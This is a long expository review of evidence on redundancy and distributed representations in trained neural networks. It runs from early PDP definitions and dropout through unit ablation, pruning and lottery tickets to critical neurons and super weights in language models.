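# Redundancy and Distributed Representations in Trained Neural Networks: The Empirical Evidence

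## What deep-learning textbooks say about shared and distributed representations

An artificial neural network is a program that uses many small, similar calculations to turn an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog". Textbooks have long taught that such a network has a distributed representation, in which a pattern over many elements stands for each thing and each element takes part in many patterns, so the network's knowledge of dogs is not stored in any one place. They also describe trained networks as redundant, meaning that more than one part can provide the same information or have the same effect on the output. The two ideas usually appear together, though neither implies the other.

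The elements are units, also called neurons, arranged in layers. A unit multiplies each number from the layer before it by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. In the convolutional networks common in image recognition, "unit" usually means a whole feature map, which is one small calculation repeated at every position in the image. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. Nobody assigns meanings to the units in the middle layers, so what they respond to is a by-product of training.

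The activations of a layer form a vector, or a point in a space with one axis per unit. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of units. In a layer of three units, for example, the weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) define a direction that combines the first two, and an input with activations (2, 1, 5) has the value 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along it. A single unit is a direction with only one non-zero weight, such as (1, 0, 0) for the first unit. A concept can therefore correspond to a direction even when it doesn't correspond to any single unit.

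### Local and distributed codes

The usual definitions of local and distributed codes come from Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, a chapter of the two-volume work on parallel distributed processing (PDP) that revived interest in neural networks. They call a code local if it uses one computing element for each entity, and distributed if it represents each entity by a pattern of activity over many elements, each of which helps to represent many entities.

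*The Appeal of PDP* (1986), the opening chapter of the same volume, describes a toy network in which four units represent the sight of a rose or a grilled steak. The distributed rows below are that network's patterns. For comparison, the local rows encode the same two sights with one unit for each.

| Code and item | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local: rose | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
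| Local: steak | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Distributed: rose | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Distributed: steak | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

Four units can represent four things in a local code, while a distributed code in which each unit is +1 or −1 has 16 possible patterns. Once a dozen things are assigned patterns, a +1 on the first unit no longer identifies any one of them. If unit 1 is lost, the local code can no longer represent the rose, but the distributed code still separates the rose from the steak because they differ on unit 2. If unit 2 is lost too, the rose and the steak have the same remaining values, (−1, +1).

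In 1986, Hinton and colleagues' main argument for distributed codes was efficiency, not robustness. Suppose n units have to record where a point lies in a space of k dimensions. If each unit covers a small zone that doesn't overlap the others, accuracy grows only with the kth root of n. If the zones are larger and overlap, the set of active units changes each time the moving point crosses the edge of a zone, so accuracy depends on the number of edges it crosses. That number is proportional to n × r^(k−1), where r is the radius of a zone. For a feature with six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times more accurate, although each unit becomes less precise. The advantage disappears if the space contains many points at once, because the active units then fit too many combinations of points.

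Their other argument was that distributed representations help a network generalise. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it changes the outgoing weights of every unit active for "chimpanzee". If the pattern for "gorilla" shares most of those units, the new fact carries over to gorillas without any extra mechanism. They also proposed that distributed codes would lie inside modules, with different modules for different kinds of thing, such as mental images and sentence structures, so that representations would be "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Later summaries tend to omit this limit.

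*Deep Learning Essentials* (Di, Wei and Bhardwaj, 2018) states that multiple neurons represent each learned concept simultaneously and that each neuron represents more than one concept. Kim Plunkett's online textbook, *Parallel Distributed Processing*, makes only the weaker claim that individual units are "not always semantically interpretable".

### Counting regions

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) give the most mathematical textbook argument for distributed codes in the *Representation Learning* chapter of *Deep Learning*. They consider units that output 1 if a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, each pair of input values is a point on a plane, and each unit divides the plane along a straight line, outputting 1 on one side and 0 on the other. Several units together divide the plane into regions, each with its own pattern of 1s and 0s.

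How many regions can n units make? On the plane one can build up the answer a line at a time. The empty plane is one region. The first line splits it, giving two. The second line crosses the first and splits both regions, giving four. The third crosses two lines, so it passes through three regions and splits each, giving seven, which is the case the book illustrates. The fourth adds four more, for a total of 11. In general, n such units with d inputs separate at most

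C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of n. For n = 4 and d = 2 this is 1 + 4 + 6 = 11. A code with one unit per region gets four regions out of four units. The gap widens quickly: 100 units with ten inputs have 1,100 adjustable numbers and can separate about 19 trillion regions.

Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that a model with separate parameters for every region needs examples from every region, whereas a model that builds the regions out of a few shared lines can make sensible predictions about a region it has never seen. They add that a linear classifier applied to the pattern of 1s and 0s cannot produce every possible labeling of the regions. It can pick out all cars, or all green objects, but not a class of red cars and green trucks. They regard this restriction as an advantage because it limits how much the model can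 fit by accident.

The count is a sound argument about what such a code could express, but it doesn't show what training produces. Four lines drawn at random will almost always make 11 regions too, so an untrained network can have the same count as a trained one. The formula is also compatible with training that produces units which each respond to one recognisable thing.

### Directions, and units with names

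The claim that separate factors of variation correspond to separate directions comes from the same chapter. *Representation Learning* presents it as a possibility: "each direction in representation space can correspond to" a different underlying variable. Its example comes from Radford and colleagues (2015), who trained a network to generate pictures of faces. They took the vector for a man with glasses, subtracted the one for a man without glasses and added the one for a woman without glasses. The network turned the result into a picture of a woman with glasses. One direction apparently corresponded to gender and another to glasses, although nobody had labelled either during training. This is a good demonstration for two factors in one model, but they were chosen because they worked. Researchers now study how many other factors behave this way using sparse autoencoders, which are networks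 trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

As their first experimental evidence for distributed representations, Goodfellow and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues (2015), who found that hidden units in image networks often match a label a person would naturally give. This is odd evidence for a distributed code, because a unit that responds to a nameable thing looks like what Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart called a local representation.

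Part of the awkwardness goes away when we specify which concepts the code represents. The 2016 definition requires elements "that can be set separately from each other", and the chapter's example is a vector with entries such as "has fur" and "number of legs". Cat and dog are patterns over several entries, so their representations are distributed, while fur has its own entry, so its representation is local. The same network can contain both kinds. But the textbook claim is that every concept has a distributed representation, including fur, and the interpretable units are evidence against that claim in the case of fur.

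### Losing a few units

The claim that neural networks tolerate damage entered the field through a comparison with the brain. A later chapter of the 1986 volume, on general issues, observes that no single neuron seems essential to any particular cognitive process. Performance declines gradually as more neurons die, as in Alzheimer's disease, rather than collapsing at a critical point. The chapter contrasts this "graceful degradation" with a computer program in which one instruction has stopped working. It describes the brain as highly redundant, with a loss of performance "roughly similar in magnitude to the magnitude of the damage", and calls this a natural characteristic of PDP models. Among later textbooks, *Connectionism and the Mind* (2002) lists graceful degradation as one of the attractions of connectionism, and Plunkett's textbook includes it in a summary of network behavior.

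Hinton and colleagues report evidence from a small simulated network with 30 units for the letters of a word, 20 units in the middle and 30 units for features of its meaning. They trained it on 20 three-letter strings, each paired with a random meaning, until it produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Then they removed middle units, one at a time. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times. Removing a unit typically slightly worsened performance on several words without wiping out any one of them. In 83 of the failures, the network produced the exact meaning of another word, which reminded the researchers of patients who read "peach" as "apricot" after brain damage.

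The network had 20 middle units for 20 words, so a local code could have given each word its own unit. Losing one unit would then have destroyed one word, for an error rate of about 5% if all words came up equally often. The distributed network made only 1.4% errors after losing one unit. That is still about 14 times the error rate of the intact network, so whether the loss did "little harm" depends on whether one compares it with a local code or with the intact network.

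Hinton and colleagues also damaged the network by adding noise to every connection of the middle units, which cut its accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. The network relearned much faster than it had first learned, and words left out of the retraining also recovered. They considered this spontaneous recovery characteristic of a distributed code, since a network with a separate unit for each word would not show it. These results come from a network of 80 units trained on arbitrary pairs, so they are weak evidence for a general law about trained networks.

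There is also reason to doubt that distribution itself makes the code tolerant of damage. Suppose 16 things fill all 16 patterns of the four-unit code. The code is then as distributed as it can be, yet losing any unit merges the 16 things into eight indistinguishable pairs. The rose and the steak could still be told apart after the loss of one unit because most of the patterns were unused. Tolerance of damage requires spare capacity, but the efficiency argument for distributed codes is that they leave less capacity unused.

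### Dropout

Geoffrey Hinton's group introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), whose title includes the claimed mechanism. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues give a fuller account in *Dropout* (2014). For each training example, dropout randomly keeps each unit with a fixed probability p, often 0.5 in the middle layers and 0.8 for the inputs, and sets the output of the others to zero. The ordinary weight update then runs on this thinned network. A network of n units has 2^n thinned versions, which all share one set of weights, and most of them never occur during training. After training, the procedure keeps all units and multiplies their outgoing weights by p, so that the next layer receives the same input on average as it did during training.

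A unit is co-adapted when it is useful only alongside particular other units, for instance because it corrects their mistakes. Srivastava and colleagues compare co-adaptation to a conspiracy, arguing that ten plots of five people each have a better chance of succeeding than one plot that needs fifty people to play their parts. Dropout similarly favors small groups of units. At p = 0.5, all the units in a given group of five are present in one training example out of 32 on average. For a given group of fifty, the figure is about one in 10^15, so training has almost no chance to reinforce a feature that needs all fifty.

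Dropout improved accuracy on a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits. The 2012 paper gives 160 errors as the best published result for an ordinary network without special tricks. With dropout in the hidden layers, networks made about 130 errors, and about 110 when a random 20% of the pixels were dropped too. The dropout networks also had a limit on the size of their weights, which may account for some of the gain. The lower error rate does not show how dropout affected the units inside the network.

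*Regularization for Deep Learning*, another chapter of the 2016 book, links dropout to redundancy. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville imagine a unit that detects a face by finding the nose. If dropout removes that unit, the network loses the information that there is a nose. Training must then produce another unit that "redundantly encodes the presence of a nose", or one that detects the face by another feature, such as the mouth. In this account, dropout stops units from depending on particular other units and makes the network encode features redundantly.

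Srivastava and colleagues are more careful about redundancy. They raise the possibility that a network might protect itself against dropout with many copies of each unit, but reject this as a poor solution, just as repeating a message is a poor way to use a noisy line. They expect the units in a layer to keep doing different things. This fits the textbook's example of another unit detecting a face by its mouth better than its example of a second unit detecting the nose. The main explanation of dropout in *Regularization for Deep Learning* does not depend on redundancy. It treats dropout as a way to train a huge number of networks and average their predictions with little computation, which tends to reduce error whatever the individual units encode.

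Courses have mostly repeated the short explanation of dropout. In his lecture slides *Dropout*, Fleuret states that the method "increases independence between units, and distributes the representation". These two effects do not obviously go together, since a unit that is useful by itself seems more like part of a local code than a distributed one. *Dropout, Batch Normalization, and Training Tricks*, from a 2026 university course, still lists preventing co-adaptation as the first reason dropout works.

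### What "redundancy" can mean

The face example conflates several things that researchers call redundancy. The simplest is duplication, where two units respond to noses in the same way. It is also the easiest to check, by comparing the two units' activations over many images. Duplication alone does not protect a network against the loss of a unit. If the next unit responds only when both copies are active, it will stop responding when either copy is lost.

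Information can also be available in several places without any two units being alike. For example, the presence of a nose might be detectable both from a nose unit and from a combination of units that respond to eyes, skin and shadow. The usual test is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen network's activations. If a probe can detect the nose from the eye, skin and shadow units, the information is there, but the rest of the network may not use it. In that case, removing the nose unit does just as much harm as if the probe had failed.

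Some parts of a network can also substitute for one another, as the mouth unit does when it keeps the answer "face" correct without the nose unit. These parts may encode quite different features but share an effect on the output. The 1986 volume describes a slower form of substitution, in which another part of a damaged network takes over the lost part's role through further learning. The mouth unit can substitute without that learning. Researchers can look for substitutes by ablation, which removes a part's influence, usually by fixing its activation at zero or at an average, and measures the damage. Removing either the nose unit or the mouth unit alone leaves the answer correct, which suggests that the network can do without that unit. Only removing both reveals that the network needs at least one of them.

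## Removing units from trained image networks

In the simplest ablation experiment, a researcher fixes one unit of a trained network at a constant value, runs labeled images through the network and compares its accuracy with the intact network's.

To measure the effect of losing many units, which removing single units does not show, researchers remove units cumulatively in a random order and measure accuracy after each step. Plotting accuracy against the share of units removed gives a cumulative ablation curve. The curve starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends at chance, which is 10% for ten equally common classes. A random order may remove several important units early, so researchers average the curves from several random orders. The area under the average curve is a measure of robustness, since it is large if accuracy stays high until few units remain.

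### Zero or the mean

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) compared fixing a unit's activation at zero with fixing it at its mean. They tested convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Using the mean was significantly more damaging, although it may seem the gentler choice, and they used zero in the rest of their experiments.

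One likely reason is that their units turn negative values into zero, so many of them often output zero. Suppose a unit outputs 10 for one image in ten and 0 for the rest, so its mean output is 1. Fixing it at 0 gives the next layer the correct value for nine images out of ten, while fixing it at 1 gives the wrong value for all ten.

Fixing a unit at zero can also overstate how much information the network loses. If the unit's output is nearly always around 5, a zero gives the next layer an input that hardly ever occurred in training, and some of the damage comes from that unfamiliar input. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found a few cases in which fixing units at their mean did slightly less harm than fixing them at zero. Damage figures are therefore hard to compare between experiments that fix units at different constants.

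### Networks that memorise are more fragile

Morcos and colleagues studied three kinds of network: a fully connected network with two hidden layers for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits; an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10; and a 50-layer network for ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained some networks of each kind on the true labels and others on labels partly or wholly shuffled among the images.

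When labels are shuffled, an image's content doesn't predict its label, so a network can learn the labels only by memorising individual images and can't predict them for new ones. The researchers therefore measured accuracy on the training images, where every network started close to 100%. In all three cases, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer removals than those trained on true labels, although accuracy didn't always fall faster with more shuffling. Adding random noise to all the units at once produced the same contrast in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. In the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the researchers removed feature maps only from the last three layers, so those removal results don't cover damage to early layers.

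The proposed explanation is that a network that has learned a general rule needs less of its capacity than one that has memorised a list, so deleting units at random is less likely to remove anything important. Similarly, the four-unit code for roses and steaks could lose a unit only because most of its patterns were unused.

Shuffled labels are an extreme case, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks with the same architecture on the true CIFAR-10 labels. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the images and the learning rate (the size of each training step). The five networks that generalised best to new images were more robust to ablation than the five that generalised worst.

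In another set of 192 networks, two for each of 96 training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a Spearman correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. When the researchers drew 48 settings at random and chose the most robust, their choice was among the five most accurate 83% of the time but was the single most accurate only 13% of the time.

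This correlation is strong, but it comes from one small dataset, and it doesn't show that robustness to ablation makes a network generalise. A network could be robust and generalise well because it has found a simple rule. The results do show that trained networks with the same architecture and data can differ in how well they fit the damage-tolerance claim, which is that losing a few units does little harm because no single unit is indispensable.

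### Selective units and average accuracy

Researchers had often looked for units that respond mainly to one class, such as "cat neurons". To test whether such units matter more than others, Morcos and colleagues borrowed a class selectivity index from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class to which it responds most, and μ_rest is its mean activation for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity index of (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. A unit that carries a little information about every class has a low index, so the index does not fully measure the information in a unit.

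They then removed each unit by itself and measured how much the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, increased on new images. In the MNIST networks, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers and was absent in the later ones. In the ImageNet network, selective feature maps were also no more important than unselective ones.

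Morcos and Barrett (2018) told general readers in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* that neurons selective for cats were no more important than "confusing neurons" with no obvious preference. The paper it summarises goes further and suggests that highly selective units may harm performance. But these experiments measured selectivity only for classes, so a unit that responds only to wheels would have low selectivity if cars, trucks and buses were separate classes, even though it represents one recognisable thing.

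### Damage to individual classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) argued that average accuracy was the wrong measure of a unit's importance. They trained two standard convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of scenes in 365 classes. They then removed single units and measured the loss of accuracy on each class separately.

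One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it reduced overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Since the 365 classes are equally large, these two losses together lower the average by (23 + 15)/365, or 0.10 points, which is about half of the overall drop.

Average accuracy can hide a unit's importance to a single class. Suppose a network recognises each of 100 classes 80% of the time. Removing unit A reduces accuracy on one class to 30% and leaves the other 99 unchanged, while removing unit B lowers accuracy on every class by half a point. Average accuracy falls to 79.5% in both cases, so the two units look equally important if only the average is measured.

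Other units behaved like the bed unit. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the same layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no unit's removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing selective units reduced overall accuracy less than removing other units did, but reduced accuracy on the most affected class more.

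Picking out the worst-affected of 365 classes will always turn up some large losses by chance. To help rule this out, the researchers ran a control in which they randomly rotated the axes of the layer's activation space, removed one of the new directions and rotated the result back. Removing a single unit damaged its worst class more than removing a random direction did. If training had spread class information evenly over the layer, units should have been no more specialised than random directions. This result counts against the distribution claim, that each concept is spread over many units and each unit serves many concepts, at least for the information that separates one class from another.

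No class depended on just one unit. For each class, Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, always choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class. Removing five units lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made almost no difference. The information needed for a class therefore seems to lie in a small group of units, rather than in a single unit or evenly across the whole layer.

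*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018), which shares two authors with the original selectivity study, revisits the question using the largest accuracy loss in any class as the measure. It reports a correlation of about −0.22 between this measure and selectivity. Losses count as negative changes in accuracy, so removing more selective units tended to do more damage. Zhou and colleagues describe the relationship as strong, while Barrett and colleagues call it significant but relatively weak. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. Removing a selective unit by itself cannot show whether it is unimportant because another unit can do its job or because later layers hardly use it.

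More recent experiments have also found class-specific effects. In *Linking in Style* (2024), researchers perturbed each of the 2,048 units in a hidden layer of ResNet-50, another standard image network. Some units changed the predicted probability of a single class by more than 0.15 on average, and a few did so for several classes. In an audio network, according to *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), removing 22 units that responded to both angry and happy speech reduced accuracy on those two emotions, while removing random units had smaller, scattered effects. In a test on musical genres, however, removing class-specific units improved accuracy on country and pop.

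### Removing units in order of information

Amjad and colleagues ranked units by how much information each carries about the class and removed them in that order. Their main measure was mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. To calculate it, they recorded only whether each unit was active. If information is a good guide to importance, removing the least informative units first should do less damage than removing units at random.

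Ranking all the units of an MNIST network together and removing the least informative first did more damage than removing units at random. The effect was severe in networks trained with dropout. It occurred because nearly all the first-layer units ranked below the second-layer units, so the procedure removed most of the first layer before any of the second. First-layer units ranked low because they detect general features that the second layer combines, and each carries little information about the class by itself.

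When Amjad and colleagues ranked the units within each layer, the least informative were generally the safest to remove. A measure of selectivity gave similar results. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group disappears or changes sign in the pooled data. Amjad and colleagues suggest that the same effect explains the negative correlation on CIFAR-10 in the earlier study. It can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation layer by layer and traced most of it to the early layers. The two studies also used different networks. Amjad and colleagues used only fully connected ones, and the link between information and importance was weak when they trained them with batch normalisation, a rescaling of activations that the earlier study used in its convolutional networks.

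Their CIFAR-10 networks show two ways a layer can lose many units without harm. In the third hidden layer, only about 70 of the 250 units were active, so removing all the others had a negligible effect. The fourth hidden layer had 500 units, and the network lost its ability to classify only after about 250 of the most informative ones were removed. Yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. The informative units could therefore substitute for one another, and the network could do without many of them as long as enough others remained.

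Ranking units individually goes wrong when some of them are duplicates, as Amjad and colleagues point out. Suppose a network has to distinguish four equally common classes (cat, dog, car and truck) and has these three units:

| Unit | Active for | Information about the class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cat and dog | 1 bit |
| 2 | Cat and dog | 1 bit |
| 3 | Dog only | 0.81 bits |

If only two units can stay, the ranking selects units 1 and 2. Together they provide only 1 bit, enough to separate animals from vehicles, so the best guess is right 50% of the time. Keeping units 1 and 3 would separate dogs, cats and vehicles, and the best guess would be right 75% of the time. Unit 2 can be removed, though unit 1 may need larger outgoing weights to make up for its loss.

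The ranking can also undervalue units that work together. Suppose the answer is "cat" when exactly one of two units is active, and "dog" when both or neither are. If all four combinations are equally common, each unit alone provides no information about the answer, but together they determine it. Information available only from several units together is called synergy. A ranking by individual information would place these two units last, so they would be removed first, even though both are needed to tell "cat" from "dog".

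### Pruning and lottery tickets

Engineers have pruned trained networks since about 1990, removing parts to make the networks smaller. They often remove individual weights rather than whole units. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015), Han, Tran and colleagues trained a network, deleted the weights closest to zero and retrained the rest, repeating the last two steps several times. They reduced AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, and the larger VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million, with no loss of accuracy on ImageNet.

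The result shows that about a tenth of the weights are enough for the task, so the original network had spare capacity. But the surviving weights change during retraining and can learn to do what the deleted weights used to do, so the result doesn't show that the deleted weights duplicated information in the others.

Han and colleagues also pruned AlexNet without retraining, and accuracy began to fall when about a third of the weights remained, compared with a tenth when they retrained it. The network was therefore using some of the weights that retraining allowed it to do without. Even the weights that could be removed without retraining may have been useless rather than redundant. In a network for handwritten digits, for example, pruning was heaviest on the connections from the edges of the image, where there is rarely any ink.

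Retraining can repair much of the damage caused by removing weights. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), who use "neuron" to mean a single weight, deleted groups of weights by size and retrained the rest. When they deleted the largest 10% of weights, accuracy stayed 10–20% below its original level even after retraining. The permanent damage came from losing a narrow band around the largest 0.1%, and the networks recovered almost fully from losing the other groups of large weights.

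Average accuracy hides damage from pruning too. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 ImageNet networks at each level of pruning, deleting weights gradually during training. They counted the classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average:

| Weights deleted | Average accuracy | Classes significantly affected, out of 1,000 |
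|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 |

Hooker and colleagues used a 5% significance threshold, at which about 50 classes would pass the test by chance, so the 68 classes that passed at 30% pruning are weak evidence of uneven damage. At heavier pruning, far more classes passed than chance would explain. They also found that the affected classes lost more accuracy on average than they gained.

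In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) asked whether a small part of a network could have learned the task without the rest. They trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their original random values and trained this smaller network. They usually repeated the cycle, deleting about 20% of the remaining weights each time. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found subnetworks with less than 10–20% of the original weights that learned at least as fast as the full network and were at least as accurate. They called these subnetworks "winning tickets" because their starting values had apparently been lucky.

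The starting values were essential. An MNIST ticket kept the original accuracy until fewer than about 3% of the weights remained, but with new random starting values, the same arrangement of connections fell below that accuracy at about 21%. Resetting the weights erases what the surviving weights had learned, so only the choice of which weights to keep still depends on the first round of training. This makes the result even less relevant to shared information than ordinary pruning.

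The original result did not extend to larger networks. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) found that in standard versions of ResNet-20, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, heavily pruned tickets failed to match the full network and were no more accurate than randomly pruned networks. The method worked when the researchers reset the weights to their values from early in training, about 5% of the way through for ResNet-50, instead of their starting values. A small subnetwork can therefore complete the training that a large network has begun, but there is much less evidence that it could train alone from the start.

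Tickets also depend on the network that produced them. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) tried to reuse a ticket's pattern of connections in a network with different starting weights. Because two networks can learn similar units in a different order, they first matched the units and rearranged the pattern to fit. With 90% of the weights deleted from a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, rearranging the pattern raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.4%, compared with 91.2% for the original ticket. It also helped on ImageNet, but a significant gap remained. Finding a ticket still takes a lot of computation, as *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) notes, because it requires training the network over and over.

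Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, studied what a lottery ticket preserves in networks small enough to inspect completely. Most had 16 or 32 hidden units, and they learned to evaluate logical formulas. In one example, the researchers kept 25% of the weights and reset them to their starting values. The network was already 85.6% accurate before retraining, so the choice of weights carried information about the task. Retraining raised its accuracy to 96.3%, close to the full network's 97.8%, but the same features often formed in different units than in the full network.

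## Removing neurons, weights, attention heads and layers from language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Most language models are transformers, and they offer more kinds of parts to remove than the image networks above. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the stream twice. First, several attention heads work side by side, each collecting information from earlier tokens. Then a feed-forward block expands the vector into a much larger set of hidden neurons, and a weight matrix called the down-projection turns their activations back into a vector of the original size. If h is the stream entering a layer, then

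h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(Norm(h′))

where Norm rescales a vector to a standard size and h″ is the stream that enters the next layer. Researchers can remove a hidden neuron, a single weight, a head or a whole layer. Because every part adds to the same stream, whatever the other parts have already added stays in place. Removing a whole layer simply passes h on unchanged.

Most of these experiments measure damage by perplexity, which is

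exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each of the T tokens that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. Guessing evenly among a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens gives a perplexity of 150,000.

### A few critical neurons

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 models for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would ruin the model. They added random noise to a 30-token passage 100 times and ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed. Then they set the top-ranked neurons to zero, one after another, until perplexity rose at least tenfold.

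Removing three neurons from Qwen2.5-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, raised its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles from 10.23 to about 22,400, and the model answered "What is the capital of France?" with a jumble of symbols. In Gemma-7B, removing three neurons raised perplexity from 9.98 to 6.25 × 10²¹. The paper's abstract gives this rise of 20 orders of magnitude for a model the size of Qwen2.5-72B, not for Gemma-7B. A perplexity so far above the size of the vocabulary means that the model gave nearly all the probability to wrong tokens. Other models tolerated the loss of more neurons. Qwen2.5-32B lost 45 before it met the tenfold threshold, and its perplexity was then only 101.

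Qin and colleagues describe the result for Qwen2.5-72B as the loss of three neurons out of more than 1.1 billion, but that total is hard to explain. They define a neuron only as the element with index i in layer l, and they don't say how they counted. The model has 80 layers with 29,568 hidden neurons each, or about 2.4 million in total. Counting every output of every weight matrix in every layer for one token still gives only about 7 million. Most of the critical neurons were in the down-projections, so they were probably elements of the vector that the feed-forward block adds to the residual stream, rather than hidden neurons. Setting one to zero would stop the feed-forward block in one layer from changing one coordinate of the stream.

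Removing random neurons does far less damage. In Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing ten random outputs of a matrix that feeds the hidden neurons left perplexity at 13.47. Zeroing 1,000 raised it to about 25 on average, with wide variation between random draws.

For two small Llama models, the researchers also tested every combination of the four critical neurons they had found:

| Critical neurons set to zero | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
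|---|---|---|
| None | 17.92 | 13.47 |
| Any one | 18.12–18.48 | 13.44–13.67 |
| Any two | 18.98–19.68 | 13.86–14.19 |
| Any three | 22.69–24.85 | 15.39–30.22 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Removing units one at a time, as in most of the experiments on image networks, would have made all four neurons look unimportant. The table suggests that the neurons can substitute for one another, because any one of the four is enough to prevent collapse, just as either the nose unit or the mouth unit was enough to detect a face. This fits the results better than Qin and colleagues' suggestion that the neurons form a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends on the others, since losing one should then have disabled the whole group. These two models therefore satisfy half of the damage-tolerance claim, in that none of the four neurons is indispensable but losing a few units can do enormous harm.

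Models of similar size can differ greatly in how many neurons they can lose. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) tested two models that describe images, each built around a language model with seven billion parameters. LLaVA-1.5 collapsed after losing five neurons, whichever of ten kinds of object the images showed. InstructBLIP lost between 1,200 and 10,600 before it collapsed. Some of this gap may come from the method, since the researchers ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation size alone and InstructBLIP's by a combination of activation and effect on the output. In both models, the critical neurons were mainly in the part that handles language. Removing neurons from the parts that handle vision made the descriptions less accurate but did not cause a collapse.

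### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found individual weights whose removal raises perplexity by orders of magnitude. They traced these "super weights" to the down-projections, where Qin and colleagues found most of their critical neurons.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiment in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. When they zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed, OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. The other four models with listed weights also collapsed. For five more models, including Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, they had no list, so they picked the largest weights. Removing those had no measurable effect.

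Subramanian and colleagues conclude that super weights do not matter equally in all language models. Their results show that a large weight isn't necessarily important, but their method may have missed super weights in the five models. Yu and colleagues had searched for unusually large activations, not just large weights. Qin and colleagues ruined fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B by removing a few neurons, so these models do have weak points. If several parts can substitute for one another, as the four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B apparently can, removing a single weight would do little harm.

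A single weight can matter so much because it can help create an outlier, a coordinate of the residual stream that is far larger than all the others. Each weight in a down-projection multiplies the activation of one hidden neuron and adds the product to one coordinate of the stream, so a very large activation multiplied by a very large weight produces an outlier. Later layers only add to the stream, so the outlier persists until some layer cancels it. These outliers stay at the same positions, often the first token, and have nearly the same value whatever the text is about. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) report in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* that the stream at the first position in Llama-3.1-8B peaks at about 310 times the normal size in layer 2.

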